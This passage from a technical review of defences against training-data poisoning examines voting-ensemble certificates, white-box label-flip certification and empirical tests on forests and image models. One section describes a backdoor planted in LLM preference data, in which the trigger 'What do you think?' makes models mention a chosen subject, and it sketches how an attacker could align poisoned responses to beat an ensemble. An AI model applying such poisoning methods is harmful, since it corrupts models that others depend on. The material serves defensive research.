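| CIFAR-10, 10 changes ($k=50$) | 46.4% | 47.4% | 50.3% | 1,600 |
| GTSRB, 15 changes ($k=100$) | 30.2% | 32.4% | 35.0% | 3,200 |

These gains of three to five percentage points require 32 times as much training. Each member is still trained on the same amount of data on average, so accuracy hardly changes. The benefit is unreliable with smaller values of $d$. In one test on the traffic signs, with $k=50$ and $d=8$, the certified share fell by 0.8 points.

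### Is there a limit for every defence?

Better certificates seem to need more members, and accurate members need more data. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) suggest that this tension extends beyond voting. They conjecture that if the best possible learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify an input accurately, then no defence trained on $N$ examples can withstand more than about $N/n$ poisoned ones on that input. The attacker in the conjecture knows the distribution of the clean data and can insert and delete examples. An attack succeeds if it leaves the learner no more likely to be right than a random guess.

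For example, suppose a filter must learn which of 1,000 senders to trust, and knowing about one sender reveals nothing about the others. A learner needs on the order of 1,000 messages before it is likely to have seen a particular sender. In a training set of 10,000 messages, each sender appears about ten times, which is also the value of $N/n$ here. If an attacker deletes those ten messages, any learner can only guess whether to trust that sender, however it divides its data or counts its votes.

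Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for this kind of pure memorisation and for two other simple problems. In one, the learner can already tell the classes apart and only has to learn their names. In the other, the examples of each class are normally distributed around an unknown centre, with equal spread in every direction. For tasks in general, they offer an argument about telling apart two possible distributions of training data. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. To tell them apart with a fixed degree of confidence, a learner needs at least on the order of $1/\delta$ examples. An attacker can make $N$ examples from one distribution look exactly as if they came from the other by changing about $\delta N$ of them. If $\delta$ is 0.01, the learner needs at least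 on the order of 100 examples, and the attacker has to change about 1% of the data.

This argument gives the scaling that the conjecture predicts, but it does not prove the conjecture. $1/\delta$ is only a minimum for the number of clean examples, and some tasks may need far more. For those tasks, the conjecture predicts smaller attacks than this argument yields.

If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation's certificate is within a constant factor of the best possible, which is the conjectured limit. The defender can split $N$ examples into $N/n$ parts, which gives each member the $n$ examples it needs. If the winning class then leads by a share $m$ of the votes, the certificate is about $mN/(2n)$. The constant still matters in practice, and a defence that withstood ten times as much poison would be consistent with the conjecture.

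A defender should therefore also look for members that learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues tried this with data augmentation, using ready-made recipes to train each member on altered copies of its images, such as rotated or recoloured ones. Members trained this way needed only half as many images to reach the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a quarter to a third as many on the traffic signs. This let the defenders divide the data into more parts, which roughly doubled the attack size they could certify on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on the traffic signs, at similar certified accuracy.

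Wang and colleagues also examined an apparent counterexample. Defences based on nearest neighbours, which classify an image by the labels of similar training images, had certified robustness to far more poison on CIFAR-10 than Deep Partition Aggregation when low accuracy was acceptable. They measured similarity with a hand-designed description of edges and shapes. When Wang and colleagues used nearest-neighbour learners with the same description for the ensemble's members, Deep Partition Aggregation reached a similar level of robustness. The advantage had come from knowledge about images that did not have to be learned from the training data, so an attacker could not poison it.

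## Does knowing how each member learns change the worst case?

The black-box certificate for Deep Partition Aggregation assumes that the attacker can control one member's vote with each altered example, which is more than any real white-box attacker can count on. If a defender works out how many altered examples it takes to change each member's vote, the resulting certificate often covers more altered examples than one based on the votes alone, and never covers fewer.

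### The cheapest members to turn

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) uses knowledge of how each member learns to find the worst case for label flips. Its method, EnsembleCert, applies to ensembles whose members are trained on separate parts of the data. For each member and each class, the defender finds the fewest label flips that would make the member vote for that class. The defender then finds the set of members whose votes could be changed to overturn the result with the fewest total flips.

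Suppose five members vote 4 to 1 for spam. The attacker has to turn two members and might need only one flip for each, so the black-box certificate is one flip. But suppose the defender has calculated that turning the four spam voters would take 3, 5, 2 and 7 flips. Turning any two of them then takes at least 2 + 3 = 5 flips, so the white-box certificate is four.

With more than two classes, the attack that needs the fewest flips may change more votes than necessary. Suppose nine members vote 5 for "spam", 2 for "legitimate" and 2 for "advertising", with ties going to spam, and the attacker wants "legitimate" to win. Turning two spam voters would be enough, but the two easiest to turn need 4 and 6 flips, for a total of 10. If the advertising voters need only 1 and 2, the attacker can turn both of them and one spam voter with 7 flips, making the vote 5 to 4 for "legitimate".

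In general, let $f_{i,c}$ be the fewest flips that make member $i$ vote for class $c$, which is 0 for the class it already votes for. Let $v_{i,c}$ be 1 if member $i$ votes for $c$ after the attack, and 0 otherwise. To make class $b$ win, the attacker solves the integer program

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{v}\quad & \sum_i\sum_c f_{i,c}\,v_{i,c}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_i (v_{i,b}-v_{i,c})\ \ge\ \mathbf{1}[c<b]\quad\text{for every } c\ne b,\\
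& \sum_c v_{i,c}=1 \quad\text{for every } i,\qquad v_{i,c}\in\{0,1\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first condition gives $b$ at least as many votes as every other class, and at least one more than any class that would beat it in a tie. The second gives each member exactly one vote. The certificate is one less than the smallest objective value over all classes $b$ other than the original winner.

Ten members and ten classes already allow $10^{10}$ combinations of votes, so the defender needs a shortcut. Mohgaonkar and colleagues require $b$ to beat only the original winner. If a third class then finishes ahead of both, the same flips are a successful attack in favour of that class, so the shortcut doesn't change the least poisoning needed over all classes.

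The remaining problem is a multiple-choice knapsack problem, in which the attacker chooses one option for each member to close the gap between the winner and $b$ with the least total poisoning. A member that voted for the winner can narrow the gap by two if it switches to $b$, or by one if it switches to whichever other class requires the least poisoning. A member that voted for a third class can narrow it by one if it switches to $b$. Any member can also stay as it is, which requires no poisoning.

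The defender goes through the members one at a time and records the fewest flips needed for each possible reduction in the margin. In the example with five members, the first two spam voters take 3 and 5 flips to change, so narrowing the margin by two takes 3 flips and narrowing it by four takes 8. The third voter takes 2, which lowers these totals to 2 and 5. The fourth takes 7 and lowers neither. Overturning a margin of three requires a reduction of four, so the attacker needs 5 flips. For each class, the work grows only with the square of the number of members.

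### How many flips does it take to turn one member?

The second step is easier than finding the fewest false labels that would change each member's vote. To find that number exactly, the defender has to know how the member would vote after training on any set of false labels, and there are far too many sets to try. Nobody can yet do this for ordinary neural networks. The exact number can be found for a network with infinitely many units in each layer, because training such a network is mathematically equivalent to a much simpler method.

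The simpler method uses a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two inputs. The neural tangent kernel of a network $f$ with parameters $\theta$ is

$$Q(x,x')=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')\big],$$

averaged over the random parameters the network starts with. The score is high if adjusting the parameters to raise the output on $x$ would also raise it on $x'$. With a suitable loss, the infinitely wide network makes the same predictions as a support vector machine that uses this kernel. If the labels $y_i$ are $+1$ and $-1$, the prediction for an input $x$ is the sign of

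$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,y_i\,Q(x_i,x),\qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le C,$$

where training chooses the weights $\alpha_i$, and $C$ limits how much any one example can count.

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, used this equivalence in a method called LabelCert, which they describe as the first exact certificate against a poisoning attack on neural networks. The attacker's problem contains a training problem, which they replaced with the equations its solution must satisfy. They then rewrote the whole problem as a linear program in which some variables, including the labels, must be whole numbers. Solving it gives the true worst case, so researchers can compare network designs. Black-box certificates don't allow this comparison, because their bounds may be closer to the true worst case for some designs than for others. On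 a small social network of karate club members, flipping one label could cut the accuracy of a standard graph network by 50%. A version without the usual non-linear step was much more robust.

LabelCert is practical only for a few hundred labels. ScaLabelCert, which Mohgaonkar and colleagues developed to supply the costs for EnsembleCert, avoids most of the work by choosing a small $C$. If

$$C\sum_j |Q(x_i,x_j)|\le 1\quad\text{for every training example } i,$$

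then increasing any $\alpha_i$ never worsens the support vector machine's training objective, so every $\alpha_i$ ends up at its upper limit $C$, whatever the labels are. False labels can no longer change the weights, and the prediction becomes a weighted vote of the training labels, in which examples similar to the input count for more.

The attacker's best plan is then to flip the labels that contribute most to the score. Suppose seven labelled messages contribute 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, −2 and −3 to the score of a message, a total of 10 in favour of spam. Flipping a label reverses its contribution, so the attacker must flip labels whose contributions add up to more than 5, half the total. The largest contribution is exactly 5, which is not quite enough, but the two largest add up to 9, and flipping both brings the score down to −8. The attacker therefore needs two flips to change this member's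 prediction. For this kind of learner, the same calculation proves how many flips are needed and shows which labels to flip.

With several classes, the exact amount of poisoning needed to make a member predict a particular class is again hard to compute, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculated a lower and an upper bound on it. The lower bound is enough for a valid certificate, and in their tests the two bounds gave almost the same result for the ensemble.

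### Ten parts against a thousand

The EnsembleCert experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with features from the same pretrained models that Levine and Feizi used in their label-flip version. The members in the table below used kernel regression, which here corresponds to a wide network trained with squared loss and a strong penalty on large parameters. The last column gives the black-box results for the members that Levine and Feizi trained, except for the small ensembles, where it gives the most that any black-box certificate could give.

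| Dataset | Parts | Median flips, kernel regression, white-box | Median flips, earlier members, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 219 | at most 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 173 | 392 |
| MNIST | 12 | 356 | at most 6 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 82 | 485 |

With ten members, knowing how they learn raises the provable number more than fortyfold. With 1,000 members trained on 50 images each, it doesn't raise the number at all, because flipping a single label is often enough to change the prediction of a member with so few labels.

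Mohgaonkar and colleagues conclude that strong guarantees do not require large ensembles, but the table only partly supports this. With the same kind of member, ten parts give a stronger guarantee than a thousand, but both fall well short of the 392 flips that Levine and Feizi had certified with a thousand parts and different members. The comparison even slightly favours the newer method, because its medians cover only correctly classified images, while the earlier ones count every misclassified image as a failure.

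Against larger attacks, though, a single model can do better than an ensemble. A single wide network trained on all of CIFAR-10 kept some correct predictions certified up to 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the labels, while the ensemble of 1,000 cannot certify anything beyond 500. In several tests, the single model also had much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model. On the digits 1 and 7, a single regression model still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at the number of flips where its best ensemble, with ten parts, reached zero.

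### Why splitting the data can help or hurt

An ensemble can be easier to attack than a single model. Suppose a model weighs 1,000 labels equally, and 600 of them favour spam. The attacker needs 101 flips to reverse the majority. If the provider instead splits the labels among ten members, each with 60 of its 100 labels in favour of spam, the attacker needs 11 flips to turn one member and 66 to turn the six that make a majority. The attack takes fewer flips because the attacker can ignore the other four members, much as a party can win an election with narrow victories in just over half the districts.

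The opposite happens if flipping a few labels can change a model's prediction no matter how much training data it has. If three flips are always enough, an attacker needs three against a single model, 18 against an ensemble of ten, and 153 against an ensemble of a hundred.

This fits what Mohgaonkar and colleagues found when they varied the penalty on large parameters. With a very weak penalty, a few flips could change a member's prediction even when the member had plenty of data, and the median certificate on CIFAR-10 grew almost in proportion to the number of parts. With a strong penalty, the median certificate shrank as the number of parts grew. The trend reversed somewhere between penalties of 1 and 5 on CIFAR-10, and at a different value on MNIST. For support vector machines with a small $C$, the number of parts made little difference on CIFAR-10 until the parts became very small.

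It also explains why an extreme split can work well. If each of the 1,000 labels above had its own member, the attacker would again need 101 flips, because the ensemble would count all the labels. Levine and Feizi's 13,007-member ensemble for the digits 1 and 7 works nearly this way.

By contrast, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that the defender should use as many parts as possible, because a certificate based on votes can't exceed half the number of parts. (Lukas Gosch and Stephan Günnemann are authors of both papers.) They see a shortage of data as the main obstacle. On Cora-ML, a standard graph dataset with seven classes, 281 parts leave each member with four labels on average. With 80 parts, the vote is right only about 40% of the time, compared with 79% for a single network.

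The remedy is to let each member label more of the data itself. The member first spreads its few labels to neighbouring points in the graph, then trains a network and adopts that network's most confident predictions as further labels. These extra labels come only from the member's own part, so a flipped label still affects just one member. The method considerably improved the certificates on several datasets while keeping accuracy competitive.

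The two papers disagree less than they seem to. A black-box certificate for a single model is always zero, however robust the model is, so a defender who can only count votes must split the data into many parts to prove any robustness. A defender who can calculate how much poisoning it takes to change each member's vote doesn't need to split the data, and may find that doing so has made the system weaker. A rising black-box certificate therefore means that the defender can prove more, but the true worst case may be getting worse.

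### How far the white-box results reach

The exact results hold only for infinitely wide networks. For a network whose narrowest layer has $w$ units, the difference from the kernel method is, with high probability, at most proportional to $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$. That ratio is about 0.22 for a width of 1,000 and 0.014 for a width of a million, before multiplying by a constant that depends on the network. The networks were also very simple. The one for CIFAR-10 had a single hidden layer with no non-linear step, so it could only compute a linear function of its input features.

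Ordinary networks need another way to find how many label flips would turn a member to another class. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tried an existing method that tracks, at each training step, the range of values each parameter could take if some labels were false. It only checks whether a prediction is safe against a given number of flips, but the defender can raise that number until the proof fails and use the result as a lower bound on the flips needed to reach any other class. On CIFAR-10, this improved clearly on the black-box certificate for linear networks of finite width. But the ranges widen quickly during training, and the method was so slow that the tests used only a few parts.

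The attacker in these tests could change only labels. All the members shared features learned from the training images, so an attacker who can alter or insert images could corrupt every member at once. EnsembleCert could combine counts for other kinds of attack, such as the number of images whose pixels must change, but efficient methods for calculating those counts are lacking. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) provides white-box certificates for altered features, including backdoors, but these are again for very wide networks and cover single models rather than votes.

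A white-box certificate also holds for only one learning procedure. If the provider weakens the penalty on large parameters or switches to another network, it has to redo all the calculations, whereas for a black-box certificate it only has to count the new votes. For support vector machines on CIFAR-10, the white-box calculation took about five seconds per image with 50 parts and nearly two minutes with 500.

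### When the attacker can only add examples

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that voting certificates may greatly overstate the danger from an attacker who can only insert examples and wants to lower overall accuracy. The certificates cover an attacker who fully controls any member it poisons, can use different poison for each test input, and can delete or alter clean examples. An attacker limited to insertions can't reliably do any of these things.

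They compare certificates with the damage that the best known attacks cause. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble with 500 parts has no certified predictions left when the attacker may change 0.5% of the training data. Yet the strongest attack they cite, with a budget of 3%, lowers the accuracy of a single undefended network only from 95% to 81%. On MNIST, an ensemble with 1,200 parts has no certified predictions left at 1%, while the attack at 3% lowers a single network's accuracy from over 99% to about 90%.

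The gap is real, but the certificates had to fall to zero at about those budgets. A certificate based on votes can cover at most half as many poisoned images as there are parts, and the budgets are exactly that, 250 images for 500 parts and 600 for 1,200. The zeros therefore don't measure how vulnerable the data are. The attacks give only a lower bound on the possible damage. Suya and colleagues make the reasonable but unproven guess that a far stronger attack is unlikely to exist, because neural networks have proved harder to poison than linear models, and some datasets resist all known attacks even with linear models.

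For linear models, they also prove a limit on the damage. Let $h_c$ be the model trained on clean data and $h_p$ the model trained on the same data plus poison, where the poison is a fraction $\epsilon$ of the clean data. Let $L$ be the average loss on clean data, $L_p$ the average loss on the poison, and $\ell_{\max}$ the largest loss that $h_c$ could have on any example the attacker may insert. With a loss of at least 1 for every mistake, as in a support vector machine,

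$$\text{error}(h_p)\ \le\ L(h_p)+\epsilon L_p(h_p)\ \le\ L(h_c)+\epsilon L_p(h_c)\ \le\ L(h_c)+\epsilon\,\ell_{\max}.$$

The middle step holds because training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the combined data, so $h_p$'s loss there can't exceed $h_c$'s. If the clean model has an average loss of 0.04 and the worst possible loss is 4, an attacker who adds 3% poison cannot push the error above 16%. The proof relies on knowing how the model learns, and it bounds the error over all test inputs together.

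The limit is low when the classes lie far apart and the permitted examples cannot be very extreme. This matches the results of Suya and colleagues, who ran four attacks, each with 3% poison, against undefended support vector machines. The best attack raised the error by 2.4 percentage points on the digits 1 and 7, and by 31.9 points on the Enron emails. For the digits, the distance between the two classes, measured along the direction the model uses to separate them, was 23% of the range that permitted examples could cover, compared with 1% for Enron.

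They then let the attacker insert invalid digit images, with pixel values up to ten times the normal maximum. The clean data and the clean model stayed the same, but the attack now raised the error by 15.6 points instead of 2.4. A black-box certificate would not change, because it doesn't limit what an inserted example may look like.

Better features also helped. Suya and colleagues trained linear models to tell trucks from ships, using features from networks at different stages of training. The better the network, the farther apart the classes were and the less damage the attacks did. This suggests that good features, if the attacker cannot change them, protect a model against inserted examples as well as flipped labels.

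## What do tests with attacks not adapted to the ensemble show?

Certificates hold against the strongest attacker their assumptions allow. Most experiments on ensembles use a far weaker attacker, who poisons examples at random or reuses an attack written for a single model. Ensembles often do well in these experiments, sometimes against hundreds of times more poison than any vote-based certificate could cover. Whether these results should reassure a defender depends on why the ensembles do well.

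### Random false labels

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* trained forests of 100 trees on 8,000 images of handwritten digits (MNIST), after giving random wrong labels to a randomly chosen 5, 10 or 20% of the images. This attack requires no knowledge of the learner. The forest lost at most 0.75 percentage points of accuracy. With 20% of the labels false, logistic regression lost 7 points and a linear support vector machine lost 5. On pictures of clothing, the forest lost at most 0.7 points and the linear models lost up to 5.0 and 6.6.

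The forest's losses are about the size of chance variation. On the digits, the 0.75-point loss is 15 of the 2,000 test images, and the study used one random seed. On the clothing pictures, the forest did slightly better with 20% false labels than with 5%.

A forest easily tolerates random label flips because they don't consistently favor any one wrong label. If 20% of the labels are false and spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, about 80% of the images that look like a given 7 are still labeled 7, and only about 2% carry any particular wrong label. A single tree may fit some of the false labels, but other trees are trained on different samples and features and fit different ones, so the errors rarely add up to a majority.

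An attacker with the same budget could do much better without knowing how forests work. The training set has roughly 800 sevens, so the attacker could relabel all of them as 1s with half of the 1,600 flips. The forest would then misclassify nearly all sevens, which would lower its accuracy by about ten percentage points.

Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, reached nearly the opposite ranking. They trained ten kinds of model to sort 8,054 malware samples into seven families, and randomly flipped 10% to 100% of the labels in each family. The forest was among the most accurate models on clean data, but its accuracy fell almost linearly as more labels were flipped, and they call it the least robust. The support vector machine's accuracy hardly changed until more than 60% of the labels were false.

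That sounds impossible, but seven classes leave a lot of room. If the false labels are spread evenly over the six wrong families, the true family remains the most common label until about 86% of the labels are false. A model that averages over many similar examples can therefore stay accurate for a long time, while a model that fits individual labels can't. (One passage in the paper places the flips in the test set. Flips there would have pulled down every accurate model at about the same rate, so the flat curve suggests that they were in the training set.)

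Bhargava and Stamp expected boosting to do badly because it concentrates on mistakes. Two of their boosted models, XGBoost and LightGBM, did only about as well as the forest or slightly better, but a plain gradient boosting machine held up well. Tree size might explain the difference, though they did not test this. Common software for plain gradient boosting grows trees at most three splits deep by default, while XGBoost and LightGBM allow larger trees, which can isolate more false labels. If this explanation is right, tolerance of randomly flipped labels depends at least as much on the settings as on whether the model is a forest or a booster.

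### Forests trained on separate parts of the data

*On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2022) tests replacing a single forest with a vote among 3 to 21 forests, each trained on its own part of the data. The assumed attacker has little or no knowledge and alters 10 to 35% of the training examples at random. Three ways of corrupting the features, such as setting them to zero, had little effect even on a single forest, but flipping labels had more. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three of the paper's four datasets, which were first balanced to make both classes equally common.

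| Dataset | Forests | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 35% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 1 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 84.3 | 69.5 |
| Musk2 | 21 | 88.2 | 89.0 | 87.5 | 81.4 |
| Spambase | 1 | 94.9 | 91.7 | 88.8 | 77.5 |
| Spambase | 21 | 90.1 | 90.5 | 90.9 | 90.2 |
| Android malware | 1 | 98.8 | 96.5 | 92.2 | 76.3 |
| Android malware | 21 | 97.1 | 97.2 | 97.3 | 96.2 |

Anisetti and colleagues mainly report each model's drop from its own clean accuracy. On Spambase with 10% poisoning, an ensemble of 21 forests shows no drop, while a single forest loses 3.2 points. But the single forest is still more accurate, at 91.7% against 90.5%, because splitting the data had already lowered the ensemble's accuracy by almost five points. The ensemble is clearly better at 20% poisoning and far better at 35%.

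As with hash bagging, splitting leaves the share of false labels in each forest unchanged. It helps because each false label now reaches only one forest, whereas most trees in a single forest share the same false labels and tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose false labels make each of 21 forests misclassify a given message with probability 0.2. If the forests err independently, the chance that 11 or more misclassify it is about 0.001.

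A better attacker would remove the independence between the forests' errors. If 210 training messages are invoices from one supplier and the attacker flips all their labels, each of the 21 forests gets about ten false labels on the same kind of message. The attacker doesn't need to know the hash function, because any even split spreads the flips over all the forests.

Anisetti and colleagues chose MD5, a hash function that cryptographers consider broken, as a worst case for these tests. But an attacker who picks examples at random doesn't exploit the hash, so the experiments can't show whether its weakness matters. After hashing, their method assigns the examples to the forests in turn, to make the parts equal in size. A label flip doesn't change this assignment, because the hash uses only the features. But one inserted example could move many later examples to different forests, so Levine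 and Feizi's certificate would not cover insertions here.

### Sending suspicious examples to one member

In *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, the same group in Milan (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2025) later asked whether the defender could do better than splitting the training data evenly. They give every training example a risk score based on its distance from the class boundary, its neighbours' labels and its position relative to the centre of each class. Their best version assigns all the examples with the highest score to one member of the ensemble. Those examples may ruin that member, but the others learn from cleaner data and can outvote it.

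The attacker sees the whole dataset but doesn't know the model or plan around the defence. The attacker flips 2 to 11% of the labels, all on positive examples, such as spam. One attack picks the examples nearest to an estimated class boundary, and the other picks those nearest to the centre of the opposite class. Against a single undefended model, the attacks lowered recall, the share of positive examples the model finds, from about 0.93 to 0.785 on average.

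On Spambase, averaged over all settings, the risk-based ensemble raised recall by 0.02 over the undefended model, compared with 0.014 for the group's earlier hash-based split. With at least 6% of the data poisoned, the gain was 0.047. On Musk2, even when the researchers told the defender exactly which examples were poisoned, the ensemble's recall was only 0.722, against 0.793 for the undefended model. The poison lay in a few clusters, so moving it out of most members left them with almost no positive examples from those regions.

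Bena and colleagues also tuned the cut-offs for their risk scores to each of the two attacks, but did not adapt the attacks to the defence. An attacker who knew the scoring rules could flip labels that score as low-risk, or make valuable clean examples look suspicious so that they all end up in the sacrificed member. The scores depend on the whole training set, so one false label can also move other examples between members. This invalidates the certificate, which assumes that each flip affects only one member.

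### Why voting helps beyond the certificate

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* best explains why voting works against more poison than the proofs cover. Its experiments used 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes. The attacker added a black patch to randomly chosen images and gave them all the same label. The table shows how often a single model and an ensemble of 16 members, each trained on a separate part of the data, then assigned test images with the patch to that class.

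| Poisoned images | Large patch, single model | Large patch, 16 members | One-pixel patch, single model | One-pixel patch, 16 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 384 | 98.3% | 97.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 1,281 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| 3,843 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 80.9% | 2.1% |

A certificate for 16 members can cover at most eight insertions or deletions. Yet against the one-pixel patch, the vote still worked with 3,843 poisoned images. Each member saw about 240 of them, the same 0.3% share as the single model, but 240 images were apparently too few to teach it that one black pixel decides the class. A learner with few poisoned examples tends to memorise those images and doesn't pick up the general rule. The paper's name for this is poisoning overfitting, meaning that an attack becomes less successful when the training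 set shrinks and the share of poison stays the same. (The members also had narrower layers than the single model, which may have contributed.)

Splitting the data hardly slows down an attacker whose trigger is easy to learn from a handful of examples. With the large patch and 384 poisoned images, each member got about 24, and the attack succeeded 97% of the time. The paper lists attacks designed to avoid poisoning overfitting as future work, but an obvious first step for an attacker who knows about the split is to choose a more conspicuous trigger. Such a trigger is easier for a filter to find, so a defender might combine the vote with a filter.

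The ensembles were much less accurate than the single model on this task. The single model classified 52.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 35.9% for three members and 18.3% for sixteen. The loss was smaller on an easier version of the task, where the model may make 100 guesses. There, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 83.2% with sixteen members. The ensembles were only 3 to 8 points more accurate than a typical member, so a defender can roughly estimate the loss by training one member on a fraction of the data before building the rest. Training sixteen narrow members took 2.9 hours instead of 5.3 for the single model, but classifying 50,000 images took 78 seconds instead of 14.

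### Certificates for generated text

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split the data for the last stage of training among many ensemble members and let them vote on every token. The ordinary vote certificate gives the number of changes to the training data that the next token can withstand. A changed token affects everything after it, so a passage can withstand only as many changes as its least robust token.

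This guarantee, which they call stability, is stricter than many users need, because a harmless change of wording counts as a failure. They therefore add a second guarantee, validity, which covers only changes to a particular harmful output. Suppose 20 members cast 10 votes for "I", 8 for "Sorry" and 2 for "Sure". Two changed votes are enough to replace "I" with "Sorry". To make "Sure" win outright, the attacker has to change six. In general, if token $c$ has $V_c$ votes and ties go against the target $t$, the attacker needs the smallest $r$ for which

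$$\sum_{c\ne t}\max\big(0,\;V_c-(V_t+r-1)\big)\le r.$$

The left side counts the votes that rivals must lose, and the right side counts the votes the attacker can move.

The formula that Ghitu and Wicker print does not give the number of vote changes needed when the target token already has votes. If the vote is 12 to 8 against the target, three changes are enough, but the formula gives 10, the number of votes each token would have in a tie. When one token has all the votes, the formula matches the number needed, apart from how ties are treated. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the validity results are too favourable wherever the target token already had votes.

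Their largest test fine-tuned 500 copies of a small language model, OLMo-2-1B, to choose the right software tool for a request. Each copy learned from 100 of the 50,000 examples. For the median request, the certificate covered about 249 changes, or 0.5% of the data, which is close to the maximum possible with 500 votes. The problem with the formula should not affect votes this close to unanimous. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning, but the test did not include a single model trained on all 50,000 examples for comparison. Running the 500 copies one after another on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

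Every copy started from the same pretrained model, which probably helps them agree. The certificate does not cover poisoning of that model's original training data, which could influence all 500 votes at once.

The guarantees were much weaker for an ensemble of 20 members trained on human preferences between pairs of responses. For OLMo-1B, the first token was guaranteed to stay the same for 94.6% of prompts after one change to the data, and for 45.5% after nine. The certified part of the response averaged 6.1 tokens after one change and half a token after nine.

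### A backdoor in the preference data

Ghitu and Wicker then tested the 20 members against a real attack with a far larger budget. The attacker altered about 10% of the preference data so that the preferred responses mentioned a chosen subject, such as Trump or Tesla, whenever the prompt ended with "What do you think?" Ghitu and Wicker measured the attack's success as the increase, relative to a model trained on clean data, in how often the model mentioned the subject after that question. For OLMo-1B with Trump as the subject, the increase was 35.7% for a single model and 1.49% for the ensemble. The ensemble did better for all three models and all four subjects. Its worst result was 5.73%, compared with 48.9% for the corresponding single model.

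The attack comes from PoisonBench, an existing framework from 2024, and was not designed for the ensemble. The researchers applied it to the preference data as a whole. The attack they describe does not use the split, the token-by-token vote or the members' training. Their certificates assume a white-box attacker who knows the architecture, the data, the training order and the settings, but the attacker in this experiment used none of this knowledge.

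Since the poison was spread over the whole dataset, each member probably learned from about 10% poisoned data, just like the single model. Poisoning overfitting and the vote itself could each explain part of the improvement. If the members bring up Trump at different points in their answers, the word seldom wins the vote at any one point. An attacker who knew this could put the same sentence at the start of every poisoned response, so that the members' votes coincide.

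Shorter training may also have contributed to the drop. The single model trained for 5,000 steps and each member for only 250, of which the first 100 were a warm-up at a reduced learning rate. The members may have learned less of everything, including the backdoor. Ghitu and Wicker don't report testing one member on its own, which would separate the effect of the shorter training and smaller dataset from that of the vote.

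### Reading the figures side by side

The studies measured different things, so comparing their results does not show that forests resist 20% poisoning or that voting cuts an attack by a factor of twenty.

| Study | Classes | Examples the attacker poisons | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, label flips | 10 | random | accuracy |
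| Bhargava and Stamp | 7 | random, the same share of each class | accuracy |
| Anisetti and colleagues | 2 | random | change in accuracy |
| Bena and colleagues | 2 | one class, chosen by position | recall |
| *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* | 1,000 | random, with a trigger | share of triggered images sent to the attacker's class |
| Ghitu and Wicker | any text | about 10% of the preference data, with a trigger | increase in mentions of a subject |

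The number of classes alone changes how much damage a given budget can do. With two classes, every false label supports the same wrong answer, and random flips defeat any learner once they reach half the data. With ten classes, the false labels are spread over nine wrong answers. This may be partly why a single forest lost six to eight points to 20% random flips in the tests by Anisetti and colleagues but less than one point on the digits. Recall needs particular care, because a filter that marks every message as spam has a recall of 1.

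Careless labelling is common, and many real attackers will use whatever tool is available, so a provider has good reason to prefer a model that does well in these tests. But none of the attackers in the tests chose the poison by working out how the ensemble's members would learn from it or how their votes would combine, so the results can't be used to estimate how much poison an informed attacker would need.

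Subtracting one study's figure from another's doesn't give that estimate either. Timber lowered the accuracy of a Spambase forest by 13 points with 10% of the labels flipped, while random flips lowered accuracy by 3.2 points in the tests by Anisetti and colleagues. But Timber attacked a forest of only 15 trees, trained on data with unequal classes, and all its flips were in one class. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

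## Does a real attacker know this much, and does secrecy help?

The attackers in those experiments knew too little to test an ensemble properly. The white-box attacker in the proofs may know more than a real attacker would, because it has the provider's training data, code and settings, and few outsiders see all of these. Whether secrecy helps an ensemble depends on what the provider hides, since an outsider can look up or imitate some of it.

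### The case against white-box assumptions

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, argue that experiments with unrealistically strong attackers give a distorted picture of the danger, because most security-critical systems are proprietary. They describe an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL:

- features: which features the attacker can read;
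- algorithm: which learning algorithm the attacker uses to prepare the poison;
- instances: which training examples the attacker has;
- leverage: which features the attacker can change.

Leverage describes what an attacker can change, not what they know. One example is a system that uses tweets and public databases of software flaws to predict which flaws criminals will exploit. An attacker may know about both sources but can only write tweets.

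To measure the effect of each dimension, they built a targeted attack called StingRay. The attacker picks training examples that resemble the target but already have the label the attacker wants the target to get, and copies some of the target's features into them. The attacker then tests the poison on a substitute model trained with whatever the attacker knows, and uses the poison only if the substitute misclassifies the target. The table shows how often the real model then misclassified the target too. The image classifier was a neural network, and the Android malware detector was a linear model.

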